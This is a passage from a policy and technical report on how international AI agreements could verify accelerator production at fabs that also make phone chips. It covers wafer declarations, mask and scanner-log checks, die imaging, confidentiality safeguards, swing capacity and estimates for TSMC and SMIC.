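N5 capacity also does not convert one-for-one into N3 capacity. Scanners that could process 10,000 N5 wafers a month could process little more than half as many on the first N3 variant, which has more EUV layers, and somewhat more than that on N3E. Because the N4 family runs on N5 machines, converting those machines to N3 may take capacity from lines that make Blackwell. Some of the growth in N3 accelerator production could therefore be production moved from N4, which a party that looked only at N3 would mistake for new supply.

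TSMC can make any of these changes inside its existing buildings, and it has good reason to, because Chiam and colleagues say it lacks the cleanroom space to install many more machines until it finishes new buildings. Until then, satellite images of construction would miss much of the extra output.

### What published proposals ask for

Existing proposals for AI agreements rarely deal with a fab's product mix. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on chip production. Under it, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of all facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips", from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. On a broad reading, "potentially" would cover every N3 fab, because an N3 line that makes only phone chips today could make accelerators later. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition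 of a production facility to an annex.

If tracking at a facility is not feasible or not in place, the draft halts production of AI chips there until the technical body approves the arrangements. This works well for a factory that makes nothing else. At a shared fab, though, phone chips could continue on the same machines, and inspectors would still need to check that none of the wafers were accelerators. Scher and colleagues say that even a complete ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring to confirm that fabs were making only other kinds. A halt would remove the need to tell wafers apart only if it covered the whole fab, which would greatly harm phone and PC makers.

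Article VI allows an annual limit on output, with the stated purpose of preventing "accumulation of excess chip production capacity" that a party could use to break out of the agreement. But a fab could stay below that limit while using a lot of capacity for phone chips and keeping it ready to switch to AI accelerators (swing capacity).

The article has a similar weakness in how it treats fabs that change purpose. Monitoring can end once a facility has been "decommissioned or repurposed" under supervision. A line that changed from accelerators to phone chips might qualify, although it could change back with a new set of masks. Under the draft, parties should avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers in data centers, because mixing them makes verification harder. Article VI has no equivalent provision for fabs.

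Other proposals concentrate on inspections. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors visit fabs to establish the quantity and nature of the chips they make. Inspectors could use floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on output. They could also examine sample chips, perhaps midway through production, to check for any hardware controls the parties had agreed on. Because the upper bound is based on installed capacity, it covers all of a mixed fab's products together. Sampling comes closer to separating AI chips from phone chips, but Wasil and colleagues propose it to check features of AI chips and don't discuss using it for that separation. The evasion they list for fabs is concealed manufacturing capability, but a mixed fab could also evade a limit by misdescribing what its declared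 machines make.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims and is not producing anything unauthorized. Inspectors could use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of inspection as highly feasible within a year. They also propose a registry of production facilities and records of every transfer along the supply chain, but leave many details of production tracking to future work. The inspection proposal treats claimed capacity as one figure, so inspectors could confirm it exactly and still not know whether the fab had made too many accelerators.

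A more recent proposal is closer to a wafer declaration. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that fabs making high-performance AI chips report their production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international registry. Governments would license production and set quotas. Chipmakers would enter each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records.

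The proposal doesn't specify whether the ledger should include phone wafers made in the same fab. If the ledger left them out, the fab's output would exceed the ledger's total every month, and inspectors would have to trust the fab's claim that the difference was phone chips. So the ledger would need to cover every wafer. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that performance on AI benchmarks could define a high-performance chip. But a fab declaring wafer starts couldn't use this or any other performance test, because the chips wouldn't be finished yet.

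*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes verification of the chip supply chain as important for many of the agreements it studies, but does not explore it in depth, since others have covered it. The paper's main contribution on fabs concerns secrecy.

### A declaration for a fab of 100,000 wafers a month

The example below is invented, with a product mix loosely based on Chiam and colleagues' estimate for N3 in 2026. A fab with a nominal capacity of 100,000 wafers a month files a plan for April to June. In late April, a phone company cuts its order by 10,000 wafers a month. The fab offers that capacity to accelerator and server customers, and in May it runs 3% above nominal capacity. Another fab processes some layers on 20,000 of the first fab's wafers. The figures assume that every wafer spends exactly three months on the line and that the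 first fab scraps 2% of them at the end.

| Field | Entry for May |
|---|---|
| Nominal capacity, for a stated process variant | 100,000 |
| Wafers in process on 1 May | 300,000 |
| Wafers started | 103,000 |
| Wafers sent to another fab for some layers | 20,000 |
| Wafers returned from another fab | 20,000 |
| Wafers finished | 98,000 |
| Wafers scrapped | 2,000 |
| Wafers in process on 31 May | 303,000 |

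These entries balance. The wafers in process on 1 May, the new starts and the returned wafers total 423,000, which equals the number of wafers that the fab finished, scrapped or sent out plus those still in process on 31 May.

The fab would split every entry except nominal capacity by class. A list of lots would support the totals, giving each lot's mask set, process variant, number of wafers, start date and home fab. May's starts would fill at least 4,120 lots of 25 wafers. The next table gives the plan and the main actual figures.

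| Class | Planned starts per month | Started in May | Finished in May | Finished in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 45,000 | 56,000 | 44,100 | 54,880 |
| Other AI-server chips | 12,000 | 14,000 | 11,760 | 13,720 |
| Phone and PC chips | 40,000 | 30,000 | 39,200 | 29,400 |
| Shared prototypes and test wafers | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Total | 100,000 | 103,000 | 98,000 | 100,940 |

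The wafers finished in May entered the line in February, before the phone company cut its order. Until August, anyone who saw only finished wafers would think the fab was keeping to its plan. If the fab continued at May's rate, it would have started another 168,000 accelerator wafers by the end of August. An annual limit should therefore apply to starts, perhaps with a credit for wafers that the fab later scraps.

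When the phone company changes its order, the fab should file a revised plan within a few days and keep the original on record. Customers change orders for ordinary commercial reasons, so a departure from the plan should not count as a violation in itself. It should have an explanation that inspectors can check, in this case that one customer ordered less and others ordered more.

The revised plan would not change the class of wafers already on the line. If the phone company no longer wanted some of the wafers the fab had started in April, the fab could finish, hold or scrap them, but they would stay in the phone class. The fab would report any scrapped wafers in that class so that the balance still included them.

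A design declared in the wrong class needs a different correction. If tests on packaged chips showed that a supposed PC processor was an accelerator, the fab would have to reclassify every wafer it had printed with that mask set. It should add the correction as a new entry and keep the old one, so that inspectors can see how often a customer's designs turned out to be more powerful than declared.

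### What order volumes would reveal

A declaration this detailed would contain information that TSMC's customers guard closely. At about 640 dies per wafer, an extra 10,000 phone wafers would supply more than six million phones before defects, so a competitor who saw a company's wafer starts in spring could learn its sales plans for the autumn. Investors could use Nvidia's wafer starts to predict its revenue. Other customers would learn who had received priority during a shortage, which would help them negotiate with TSMC.

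Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to mutual verification of advanced chip production, because it could expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC and Nvidia. They want states to be able to confirm that a chip contains no hidden backdoor or means of evading controls, which is more demanding than counting wafers and could require access to the design and the manufacturing process. A declaration of wafers by class could leave out the circuit layouts and most process settings, but it would still have to protect order volumes.

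Publishing only class totals would help hide individual companies' orders if many customers shared each class, but at a single fab they may not. If two companies ordered all 56,000 accelerator wafers in the example, each could subtract its own order from the total to learn the other's. If there were only one customer, the total would be that customer's order. Combining totals from several fabs would hide individual companies better, but it would also hide changes at a particular fab. The parties could publish the combined totals and give inspectors the figures for each site.

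Delaying publication would protect sales plans, since last year's wafer starts matter much less once the products are on sale. But a party that received the figures six months late would learn of an increase in accelerator starts only after the fab had finished the wafers, so inspectors would need the records promptly even if the public and other companies had to wait.

Cryptographic commitments could reduce how much inspectors need to see. A fab would put each lot record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of characters. The string does not reveal the record, but changing the record would produce a different string. The fab would hand over the strings when the lots started, and inspectors could later ask to see a few records and check that they matched their strings. Harack and colleagues describe combining commitments with partial disclosure as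 a way to check a large body of data while revealing only a small part of it.

Lot records have few enough plausible combinations of date, mask set and wafer count that someone could hash them all and look for matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing would prevent this. A fab could also use commitments that can be added together to prove that its hidden lot figures added up to the declared total for a class.

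Commitments would stop a fab from rewriting its records after a dispute began, but checking whether the records were true would require separate work. To test whether a lot contained phone chips, an inspector would have to see its record and probably examine a wafer, and would often learn who the customer was. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex for the business information that its inspectors handle. A chip agreement would need something similar, with only a few inspectors allowed to see lot records.

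## How an inspector could tell what a wafer carries

To find out whether a lot record is true, someone has to examine the wafer or the equipment that made it. The simple checks used under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Scher and colleagues cite, wouldn't work at a chip fab. Treaty inspectors stayed outside former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. But a 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams whatever its product class, because the circuits are a thin film on a much thicker disc.

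Inspectors would therefore need some access to the production line. The closest technical work comes from hardware assurance, a field that checks whether finished chips match their designs. Little of it covers sorting wafers by product, so much of what follows is inferred from how fabs operate.

### Blank wafers and masks

An inspector cannot tell from a blank wafer which class of chip will be made on it. The supplier usually engraves an identifier near the edge with a laser, but this identifies only the wafer itself.

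The mask is the first physical object specific to one chip design. EUV scanners shrink its pattern to a quarter of its width and height, so a pattern of 104 by 132 mm prints a field of 26 by 33 mm. On the mask, the dies are large enough that an inspector could almost use a ruler to tell a single large accelerator die from six to eight copies of a phone processor.

Masks are also convenient to check because there are few of them. One set can print many thousands of wafers. For each design, the register could hold the identifier of every mask, the layer it prints, the die's width and height, and the arrangement of dies in the field. It could also hold a hash of the layout file, which describes every shape on every layer.

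Mask makers already use machines to compare finished masks with the layout file. An inspector could watch a comparison and record the result without seeing the file, but would have to trust the machine to use the file with the registered hash. The comparison would probably keep each mask out of production for hours. The fab would also insist on enclosed equipment, since a speck of dust on an EUV mask can spoil every die it prints.

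The register would have to allow for ordinary changes. Customers revise designs to fix faults, masks wear out, and a popular product may need several copies of the same mask set. If the fab couldn't register a replacement within a few days, many legitimate lots would look suspicious.

An inspector who has matched the mask to the file would also need to establish whether the file describes a phone chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the checking of a chip into two tasks, confirming that the silicon has the claimed layout and then that the layout implements the claimed circuit. For the second task, the inspector could rerun the software that turned the circuit description into a layout. But this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern design, and the software may give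 a different result each time.

Baker and colleagues want to find hidden backdoors in chips that check compliance with AI rules. Sorting designs into product classes is much easier, because an expert with the layout file could look for the large blocks that do matrix multiplication. But that file is the customer's most valuable secret.

### Lot records and scanner logs

The factory's software records which wafers each scanner exposed, when, and with which mask. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the EUV scanners that fabs use. Its product page for one model, the *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, lists a target of at least 125 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each. At that rate, a lot of 25 wafers takes 12 minutes per layer. If the process has 20 EUV layers, the lot spends about four hours in these scanners over several months, and the logs should show about 48,000 exposures.

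An inspector would read the identifiers on the wafers, look up their lot, and check that each exposure in the scanner logs used a mask registered for the lot's declared design and layer. This check can cover every wafer without damaging any, and it reveals order volumes but nothing about the circuits.

To pass accelerator wafers off as phone wafers, a fab would have to falsify the scanner log entry for each layer. The false entries would have to match the records from mask storage and from the measuring machines, which need the true die grid to find their targets. ASML's maintenance data might provide a partial copy of the logs outside the fab's control, if ASML agreed to supply it.

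The fab could falsify the logs, because it owns most of these computers and applies the labels. If it gave an accelerator mask the identifier of a phone mask, many of the logs would be consistent but wrong. Logs are best for finding mistakes and deciding what to inspect. An inspector can't use them to establish a lot's class unless someone has compared the labels with the objects they identify.

### Die size as a first test

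The die grid is visible once a wafer has its first patterned layers. A camera inside an enclosed wafer handler could photograph the grid in seconds without damaging the wafer, and fabs already photograph wafers automatically to look for defects. An inspector could then measure the spacing of the dies from the picture and work out how many fit in one exposure field.

ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* lists a maximum field of 26 by 33 mm, the same as the older scanner's. Any die larger than 429 mm², half the field's area, must therefore have a field to itself. The sizes in the table are approximate and come from makers' figures and analysts' measurements.

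| Chip | Main use | Process | Die size | Most dies per field, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phones | N3 | 104 mm² | 8 |
| AMD MI300X, one compute die | AI data centers | N5 | 115 mm² | 7 |
| Intel Arrow Lake, compute die | PCs | N3 | 117 mm² | 7 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite | Phones | N3 | 124 mm² | 6 |
| Apple M1 Max | Computers | N5 | 432 mm² | 1 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | N4 family | 750 mm² | 1 |
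| Nvidia H100 | AI data centers | N4 family | 814 mm² | 1 |

The size test works for the H100 and the phone processors, but it misclassifies other chips. AMD builds the MI300X from eight small compute dies on top of larger supporting dies, and uses the same design for its N3 successor, the MI350X. An inspector going by size alone would class wafers of those compute dies with the phone and PC chips, and would mistake Apple's M1 Max, Nvidia's gaming GPU, and many large server processors and switch chips for accelerators.

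Size is more useful for checking a particular declaration. If a fab has declared that a lot contains phone processors and the camera shows one die per field, the declaration is wrong. The exact grid can also help identify a design, because an inspector could measure it to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and two unrelated designs are unlikely to share both width and height.

A cheating customer could, however, design an accelerator die with exactly the same outline as a registered phone chip. AMD's products show that a compute die of about that size is practical. So the correct grid rules out a careless substitution or a large accelerator, but not an accelerator die deliberately designed to match the phone chip's outline.

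Future scanners will complicate the measurement. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* describes a machine that prints finer detail but has a field half the size. *Stitching enablement for anamorphic imaging* (Maslow, Wiaux and colleagues, 2020) gives this field as 26 by 16.5 mm and notes that most chips, but not all, would fit. A larger die would need two exposures joined along an edge, so the scanner would log more exposures per wafer and sometimes two masks for one layer.

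Larger masks would remove the need for joining. All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* reports plans for a pilot in 2031 and volume production from 2033. An agreement should therefore refer to the die's dimensions, because "one die per field" will mean different things on different machines.

### The surface and the electrical test

The top of a finished wafer gives better evidence than its grid. The last metal layers carry power across each die and end in thousands of contact points, where the packaging line attaches small metal bumps. An accelerator with high-bandwidth memory needs dense strips of contacts to connect to it. The H100's memory interface is 5,120 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for a recent iPhone processor. An inspector with an ordinary microscope should be able to see the difference in contacts within minutes, without damaging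 the wafer.

But the contacts mainly show how a die connects to its neighbours. In the MI300X, the memory interface is on the supporting dies, so the compute dies have no memory-interface strips, and neither do Cerebras's chips. A large Mac processor is an intermediate case, with a wide interface to ordinary memory. The contact pattern is good evidence when it closely matches a registered design, but weaker when an inspector has to interpret it without one.

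An inspector could also use the electrical test to check whether a wafer carries the registered design. The test machine's needles sit on a probe card, a plate made to fit the contact points of one design. A program sends signals to the die and checks the responses. The inspector could choose a wafer that had already passed, watch the operator fit the registered probe card, and have the test repeated with a registered version of the program. A wafer of a different product would almost certainly fail, either because the needles missed the contacts or because the circuits gave the wrong responses.

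Repeating the test would mostly take machine time. If each die took ten seconds and the machine tested four at once, a wafer of 640 phone chips would take about 27 minutes. The needles leave small marks on the contacts, which can tolerate only a few tests, so inspectors could not keep retesting the same wafer. They might also have to visit another site, since some customers send wafers to outside companies for testing.

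The main weakness is that the customer writes the test program. A dishonest customer could add a small circuit to an accelerator to give the expected replies, and write a program that tests little else. Passing the test also would not establish the chip's total processing performance, because probes may not deliver enough power to run every part of a large chip at full speed, and many programs test the parts one after another.

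### Imaging the layers of a die

The most direct evidence comes from looking at the circuits. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual method, in which a laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time by polishing or etching and photographs each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope or a similar instrument.

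*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that this destroys the sample and requires expensive equipment and many hours of an operator's time. X-ray imaging can leave the sample intact, but getting enough detail has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Infrared light also passes through silicon without harming it, but gives a less detailed picture.

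Dorschel and colleagues studied images of four chips made on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometers. An earlier team had tried to find a few small circuits that differed from the design file, and most of its false alarms and all of its misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. Dorschel and colleagues found that the designs were part of the problem, because some circuits with different functions looked the same in the images. The same check would presumably be even harder on N3, which is several generations beyond 28 nanometers.

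Identifying a wafer's class is much easier than detecting tampering. Tampering may change only a handful of transistors, whereas an accelerator's matrix-multiply blocks occupy a large part of the die, and their arrangement is visible at a scale far coarser than a single transistor.

Using larger pixels makes imaging much faster. Suppose an electron microscope records 20 million pixels a second. Photographing one layer of a 100 mm² die with pixels 5 nanometers wide requires 4 trillion pixels and takes a little over two days. With pixels 100 nanometers wide, the same layer takes about eight minutes. These rough estimates leave out the time for preparing the sample and moving it under the microscope, so a real examination would probably take a day or more.

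The inspector can also choose an easier layer to image. The 2015 paper cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Baker and colleagues suggest doing a full examination on many copies of a chip at once, each stripped to a different layer, and cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. A phone wafer could supply 100 copies and still have more than 500 dies left. Each die would cost about $30 if the wafer sells for $20,000.

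Independent laboratories already take apart new phone processors, including chips made on N3, and publish pictures of their main blocks. So the method can work on current phone chips, at least when a laboratory has time and can destroy a few samples.

Finding repeated blocks isn't enough to identify an AI accelerator, because every GPU has them, including those in phones. Baker and colleagues propose checking a chip's stated performance by counting the operations it can perform per clock cycle and measuring its clock speed separately. In the H100, each of 132 active blocks can do 2,048 16-bit multiply-accumulate operations per cycle, or 270,336 in all. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, with two operations for each multiply-accumulate, that gives the advertised 989 trillion operations a second. An image would show 144 blocks, including the 12 that Nvidia switches off, so an estimate based on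 the image would be about 9% too high.

An inspector with an unpowered die would have to assume a clock speed, and assuming a high one gives an upper limit on the die's performance. At 3 billion cycles a second, a die with fewer than 50,000 16-bit multiply-accumulate units could not reach the US threshold of 4,800 TPP through 16-bit arithmetic. The inspector would have to count the units for other number formats separately.

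Even an accurate total can mislead when a product uses several small dies. The MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, or roughly 2,600 for each of its eight compute dies, which is well under the threshold. Performance density separates these chips better because it accounts for their small area. It is about 23 for an MI300X compute die, 19 for the H100, and 3 for a 104 mm² phone processor with a TPP of 280. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which is also hard to classify by product, falls in between at 9.

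Density would help an inspector find a small accelerator die that had the same outline as a phone chip. The inspector might be able to estimate density without destroying the wafer, by photographing the die through the back of the wafer with infrared light. The image would show less detail than an electron microscope's, but the blocks are large. The method would have to be tested on real N3 wafers, because their silicon may absorb or scatter too much light at full thickness.

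### What inspectors would learn about a design

Each of these methods would reveal something about the customer's chip, and those that reveal the most about its circuits usually identify its class with the most certainty.

| Method | What an inspector could learn about the design |
|---|---|
| Scanner logs | Number of layers, mask revisions, production schedule |
| Photograph of the die grid | Die dimensions |
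| Microscope view of the top surface | Memory interface, power supply, connections to other dies |
| Repeated electrical test | Share of working dies, test methods, perhaps power use |
| Coarse image of one layer | Number and size of the main blocks |
| Detailed images of every layer | Potentially the whole circuit |
| Layout file | The whole physical design, ready to copy |

Once a phone is on sale, a competitor can buy one and photograph its processor, so a coarse image in an inspector's files reveals little. But wafers in the fab often carry products that customers have not yet announced, and seeing the main blocks several months early could help a rival plan its own chip. TSMC itself also closely guards the share of dies that work.

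Baker and colleagues point out that hackers have reportedly already stolen much of the design information for leading AI chips, which may reduce the harm from disclosing it. That is unlikely to persuade Nvidia or Apple, because an inspector would see their new designs rather than the old ones that may have leaked.

A device could instead examine the wafer and report only whether it matched the registered design. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead and its owner wants to hide how the warhead works. In the 1990s, American laboratories built systems that measured an object's radiation, compared the result with a stored template and displayed only pass or fail. The electronics that keep the measurement from the inspector are called an information barrier.

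In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a set of detectors behind it. Beforehand, the owner loads each detector with a hidden count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The inspector sees uneven totals if the object is a fake. The inspector also decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set to hide a fake.

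Both approaches have known weaknesses. If the first object, used to make the template, is a fake, all later fakes of the same kind will pass. If the owner builds the device, it may contain a hidden switch that always produces a pass, and if the inspector builds it, it may secretly store the measurement. A loose match lets good imitations through, while a strict one rejects genuine objects because no two are exactly alike. Repeated tests on carefully chosen objects can also gradually reveal the secret.

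Some of these problems are smaller for chips. Inspectors can't buy a warhead to use as a reference, but once a phone is on sale they can buy 20 of them in different shops and make a template from their processors. A chip template could also be quite coarse, since it only has to distinguish a phone processor from an accelerator, and a coarse template contains less information worth stealing.

Baker and colleagues warn that technologies for protecting secrets are secure only on equipment that the inspecting side has other reasons to trust. One common solution is to build many identical devices, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and use the rest. Simple, old components also help, and researchers in warhead verification have built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s. Inspectors at a TSMC fab would be wise to avoid a device that depends on chips made by TSMC.

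A device of this kind could suffice for routine lots, but not for registering a new design. A match shows only that a wafer carries the registered design, so if the customer had registered an accelerator as a phone chip, every wafer would still match. Someone therefore has to examine each new design more closely once, using its first prototype wafers, and count its multiply-accumulate units. Even a few hundred designs a year would be far fewer than the tens of thousands of lots in a large fab. The customer's engineers could be present, and the inspectors could leave with only the class and the template, sealed inside the device.

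### One lot followed to a verdict

In this invented example, a phone company has registered a processor measuring 12.8 by 8.1 mm, with eight dies in each exposure field. Inspectors examined a prototype in January, estimated its performance density at 3 and sealed a template of its transistor layers in a matching device. On 12 May an inspector picks one lot at random from the fab's list of phone-class lots in production. The lot has 25 wafers, entered the line in early April and is waiting for its next wiring layer.

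The identifiers on the wafers match the lot record. The scanner logs show 34 exposed layers, but the mask for one of them is missing from the register. The fab explains that the original mask developed a defect and that it switched to a copy the week before. The inspector watches a machine compare the copy with the registered layout file, and the two match. The fab registers the copy late and receives a note for poor record-keeping.

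A camera photographs all 25 wafers. The sawing lanes add 0.08 mm to each dimension, so the grid of dies should repeat every 12.88 mm one way and 8.18 mm the other, and it does on every wafer. This rules out a large accelerator, but not a small accelerator die with a copied outline.

If the inspector left now and asked to see the finished lot in July, the fab would have two months to replace it with a genuine one. The mid-production sampling that Wasil and colleagues suggest suits this case better, because the transistors are complete and the arrangement of the main blocks is fixed. The inspector picks one wafer at random and seals it in a container, and the other 24 continue through production. The fab loses about 640 phone processors, not allowing for defects, and the agreement would need to specify who pays for them.

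In a shared laboratory at the site, technicians cut out three dies, strip them down to the transistor layers and put them in the device. The device reports that two dies match and the third does not. They find that they polished the third die unevenly, and a fourth die from the same wafer matches. The agreement should have specified in advance how many retries are allowed, because an inspector who accepts every explanation for a failure will eventually accept a false one.

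By 15 May the inspector can record the lot as consistent with its declared class, more than two months before it leaves the line. The laboratory destroys the remains of the wafer while an engineer from the phone company watches. In July the inspector returns, reads the identifiers on the 24 finished wafers and has the electrical test repeated on two of them. Both pass, with nearly the same dies working as in the first test.

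If the fourth die had also failed to match, the inspector would have asked the fab to hold the lot while the laboratory photographed a die openly, with the customer present. A density near 3 would suggest an unregistered revision of the phone chip. A density near 20 would mean the wafer carried an accelerator, and every other wafer made from the same masks would be suspect, including any that had already left the fab.

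## What mixed use does to counting by site

Examining lots takes inspectors onto the production line and close to customers' designs. The parties to an agreement might prefer to stay outside and estimate accelerator output from what they can learn about the whole site. Any such estimate has the form

accelerators = finished wafers × accelerator share × usable accelerators per wafer

The number of finished wafers covers every product the fab makes. The accelerator share is the fraction of those wafers that carry accelerators. The number of usable accelerators per wafer depends on die size, how many dies work and how many go into each accelerator.

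Outsiders can learn a good deal about a fab's total wafer output from satellite images of its floor area, the grid operator's data on its power use, equipment makers' data on machines delivered, and suppliers' data on sales of blank wafers, resist and gas. But phone chips and accelerators use the same floor, machines and materials, so these data don't reveal how the wafers divide between them. Process variants with more layers use more power and chemicals per wafer, but phone processors and accelerators often share a variant.

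Suppose a fab finishes 170,000 wafers a month, roughly TSMC's N3 capacity in 2026. The table compares a 5% error in the total with the change in product mix from 2026 to 2027 that Chiam and colleagues forecast.

| Case | All wafers | AI-related share | AI-related wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 170,000 | 60% | 102,000 |
| Total is 5% higher | 178,500 | 60% | 107,100 |
| Share rises, total unchanged | 170,000 | 86% | 146,200 |

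A 5% error in the total is 8,500 wafers a month. If the missed wafers have the same mix as the rest, 5,100 of them are AI-related. The change in mix adds 44,200 AI-related wafers a month and is not visible from outside the site. Accelerators make up about four fifths of the AI-related wafers both before and after the change, so their output alone still rises by about 35,000 wafers a month. Better satellite images or power readings could shrink the 5% error but would not reveal the change in mix.

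### Three ways to catch under-reporting

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers how a fab with declared machines might make more AI chips than it reports. Inspectors could install instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitor the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and watch the gates continuously for undeclared shipments. Baker offers these measures to illustrate how nuclear verification methods could apply to AI, not as policy recommendations. Baker thinks a combination of measures that includes the instruments could detect at least 90% of attempts to get AI chips to undeclared locations.

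At a fab that makes only accelerators, an accurate wafer count would be close to an accelerator count. At a mixed fab, each method still gives useful information about the total. A counter on a scanner would record every wafer, but it would advance the same way whichever chips the wafer carried. Even the number of exposures per wafer would be about the same, because eight phone dies on one mask can fill nearly the same rectangle as one large accelerator. An instrument that also read each mask's identifier or photographed the die grid would provide some information about the accelerator share, but inspectors would then be back to examining masks and wafers.

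Purchases of blank wafers are a good check on a site's total output, since every finished wafer began as a blank. Masks are the one major supply that differs between products. An accelerator mask set shows that a fab can make the design, but the same set could print a hundred wafers or many thousands. TSMC also makes most of its advanced masks itself, so there may be no purchase to monitor.

A monthly output of 170,000 wafers would fill 6,800 boxes of 25, or about 230 a day. Inspectors could count the boxes at the gates and compare the total with the declaration. An undeclared box would be a violation whatever it held. But the operator of a mixed fab could declare every wafer, describe some of the accelerators as phone chips, and still pass all three checks.

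### The missile factory at Votkinsk

Inspectors faced a similar problem at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia. The plant had assembled the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile banned by the INF Treaty, and it continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, and the SS-25 was longer and heavier, so an SS-20 could have left the plant inside an SS-25 canister.

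American inspectors lived beside the plant and monitored its exits for 13 years. They could X-ray a missile in its canister to check internal dimensions that differed between the two types. The treaty also let them have a few canisters opened for inspection each year. Baker counts the INF system among those with no known major failure.

A box of wafers is much harder to check than a missile canister. It fits in a car, so inspectors couldn't check only large vehicles. An X-ray machine at Votkinsk had to distinguish objects metres long, whereas wafers differ in films a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and each box holds a stack of 25. A sensitive enough machine might make out the die grid, though someone would have to test this on real boxes. It still couldn't distinguish a small accelerator die from a phone chip with the same outline.

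The box can be opened only in very clean air, because dust could ruin the wafers inside, which at $20,000 each are worth half a million dollars.

Inspectors would also have different tasks under the two agreements. At Votkinsk, they only had to establish that each missile leaving the plant was of the permitted type, because a single SS-20 would have been a violation. If an AI agreement allowed some accelerators, both accelerators and phone or PC chips could leave the fab legally, and inspectors would need a running count of each. Small errors would matter, because one box could hold enough silicon for 800 accelerators the size of Nvidia's Blackwell, before subtracting those lost to defects.

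### How much output a fab could switch

Swing capacity is wafer capacity that a fab now uses for other chips but could switch to accelerators without new machines. Chiam and colleagues estimate what would happen if TSMC moved to accelerators part of the 437,000 N3 wafers it was due to start for phones in 2026. The wafer counts and per-wafer figures below follow from their estimates.

| Phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Nvidia Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra Google TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
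|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | About 5 | About 0.3 million | About 14 |
| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | About 6 | About 1.5 million | About 14 |

The 5% row is heavily rounded, so six Rubins per wafer is the better figure. That is surprisingly low. Like Blackwell, Rubin has two compute dies close to the scanner's size limit, so a wafer has room for about 32 GPUs if every die works.

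Defects could explain the gap only if about four dies in five were unusable. The fraction of good dies is commonly approximated as e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. D would have to be about 0.2 to spoil four fifths of the dies. That rate is not absurd, since 82% of 100 mm² phone chips would still work. But Nvidia should be able to sell many of the defective dies with their faulty sections switched off. Google's TPU v7 also has two compute dies and uses a variant of the same process, yet the estimate gives more than twice as many per wafer. Unless its dies are much smaller, something other than defects must account for part of the difference.

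The gap may exist because the Rubin figure includes other chips. Nvidia's server processor, several of its network switches and some of the chips for optical links also use N3, and each Rubin needs a share of them. If these brought the total to the equivalent of four large dies per GPU, a wafer could supply only 16 GPUs before defects. About 40% of the silicon would then have to be usable to reach the published figure. The estimate may also leave out GPUs whose wafers started too late to finish in 2026. Chiam and colleagues give neither reason, and the gap remains unexplained.

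Even someone who knew the exact wafer total and the accelerator share could misjudge the number of accelerators by a factor of five. The same 109,250 wafers would give 0.7 million Rubins by the published estimate and about 3.5 million if calculated from die geometry with no defects.

Switching all the phone wafers to Rubin would add about 2.8 million accelerators a year, even at six per wafer. The new accelerators would also need memory and packaging, as Chiam and colleagues point out, so the fab could not deliver that many by changing its wafer starts alone.

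### SMIC's phone chips and accelerators

Outsiders already attempt this kind of estimate for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei designs both the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, and SMIC makes both on 7-nanometer-class processes. No published source gives an exact split of wafers between the two chip lines, and estimates of the total also differ.

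*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a CSIS report that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

Other figures are much lower. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who put the country's total output at these levels below 20,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for everything at 28 nanometers and below, which would leave considerably less for 7 nanometers. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing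 capacity with output, since a fab may not yet be using its machines fully.

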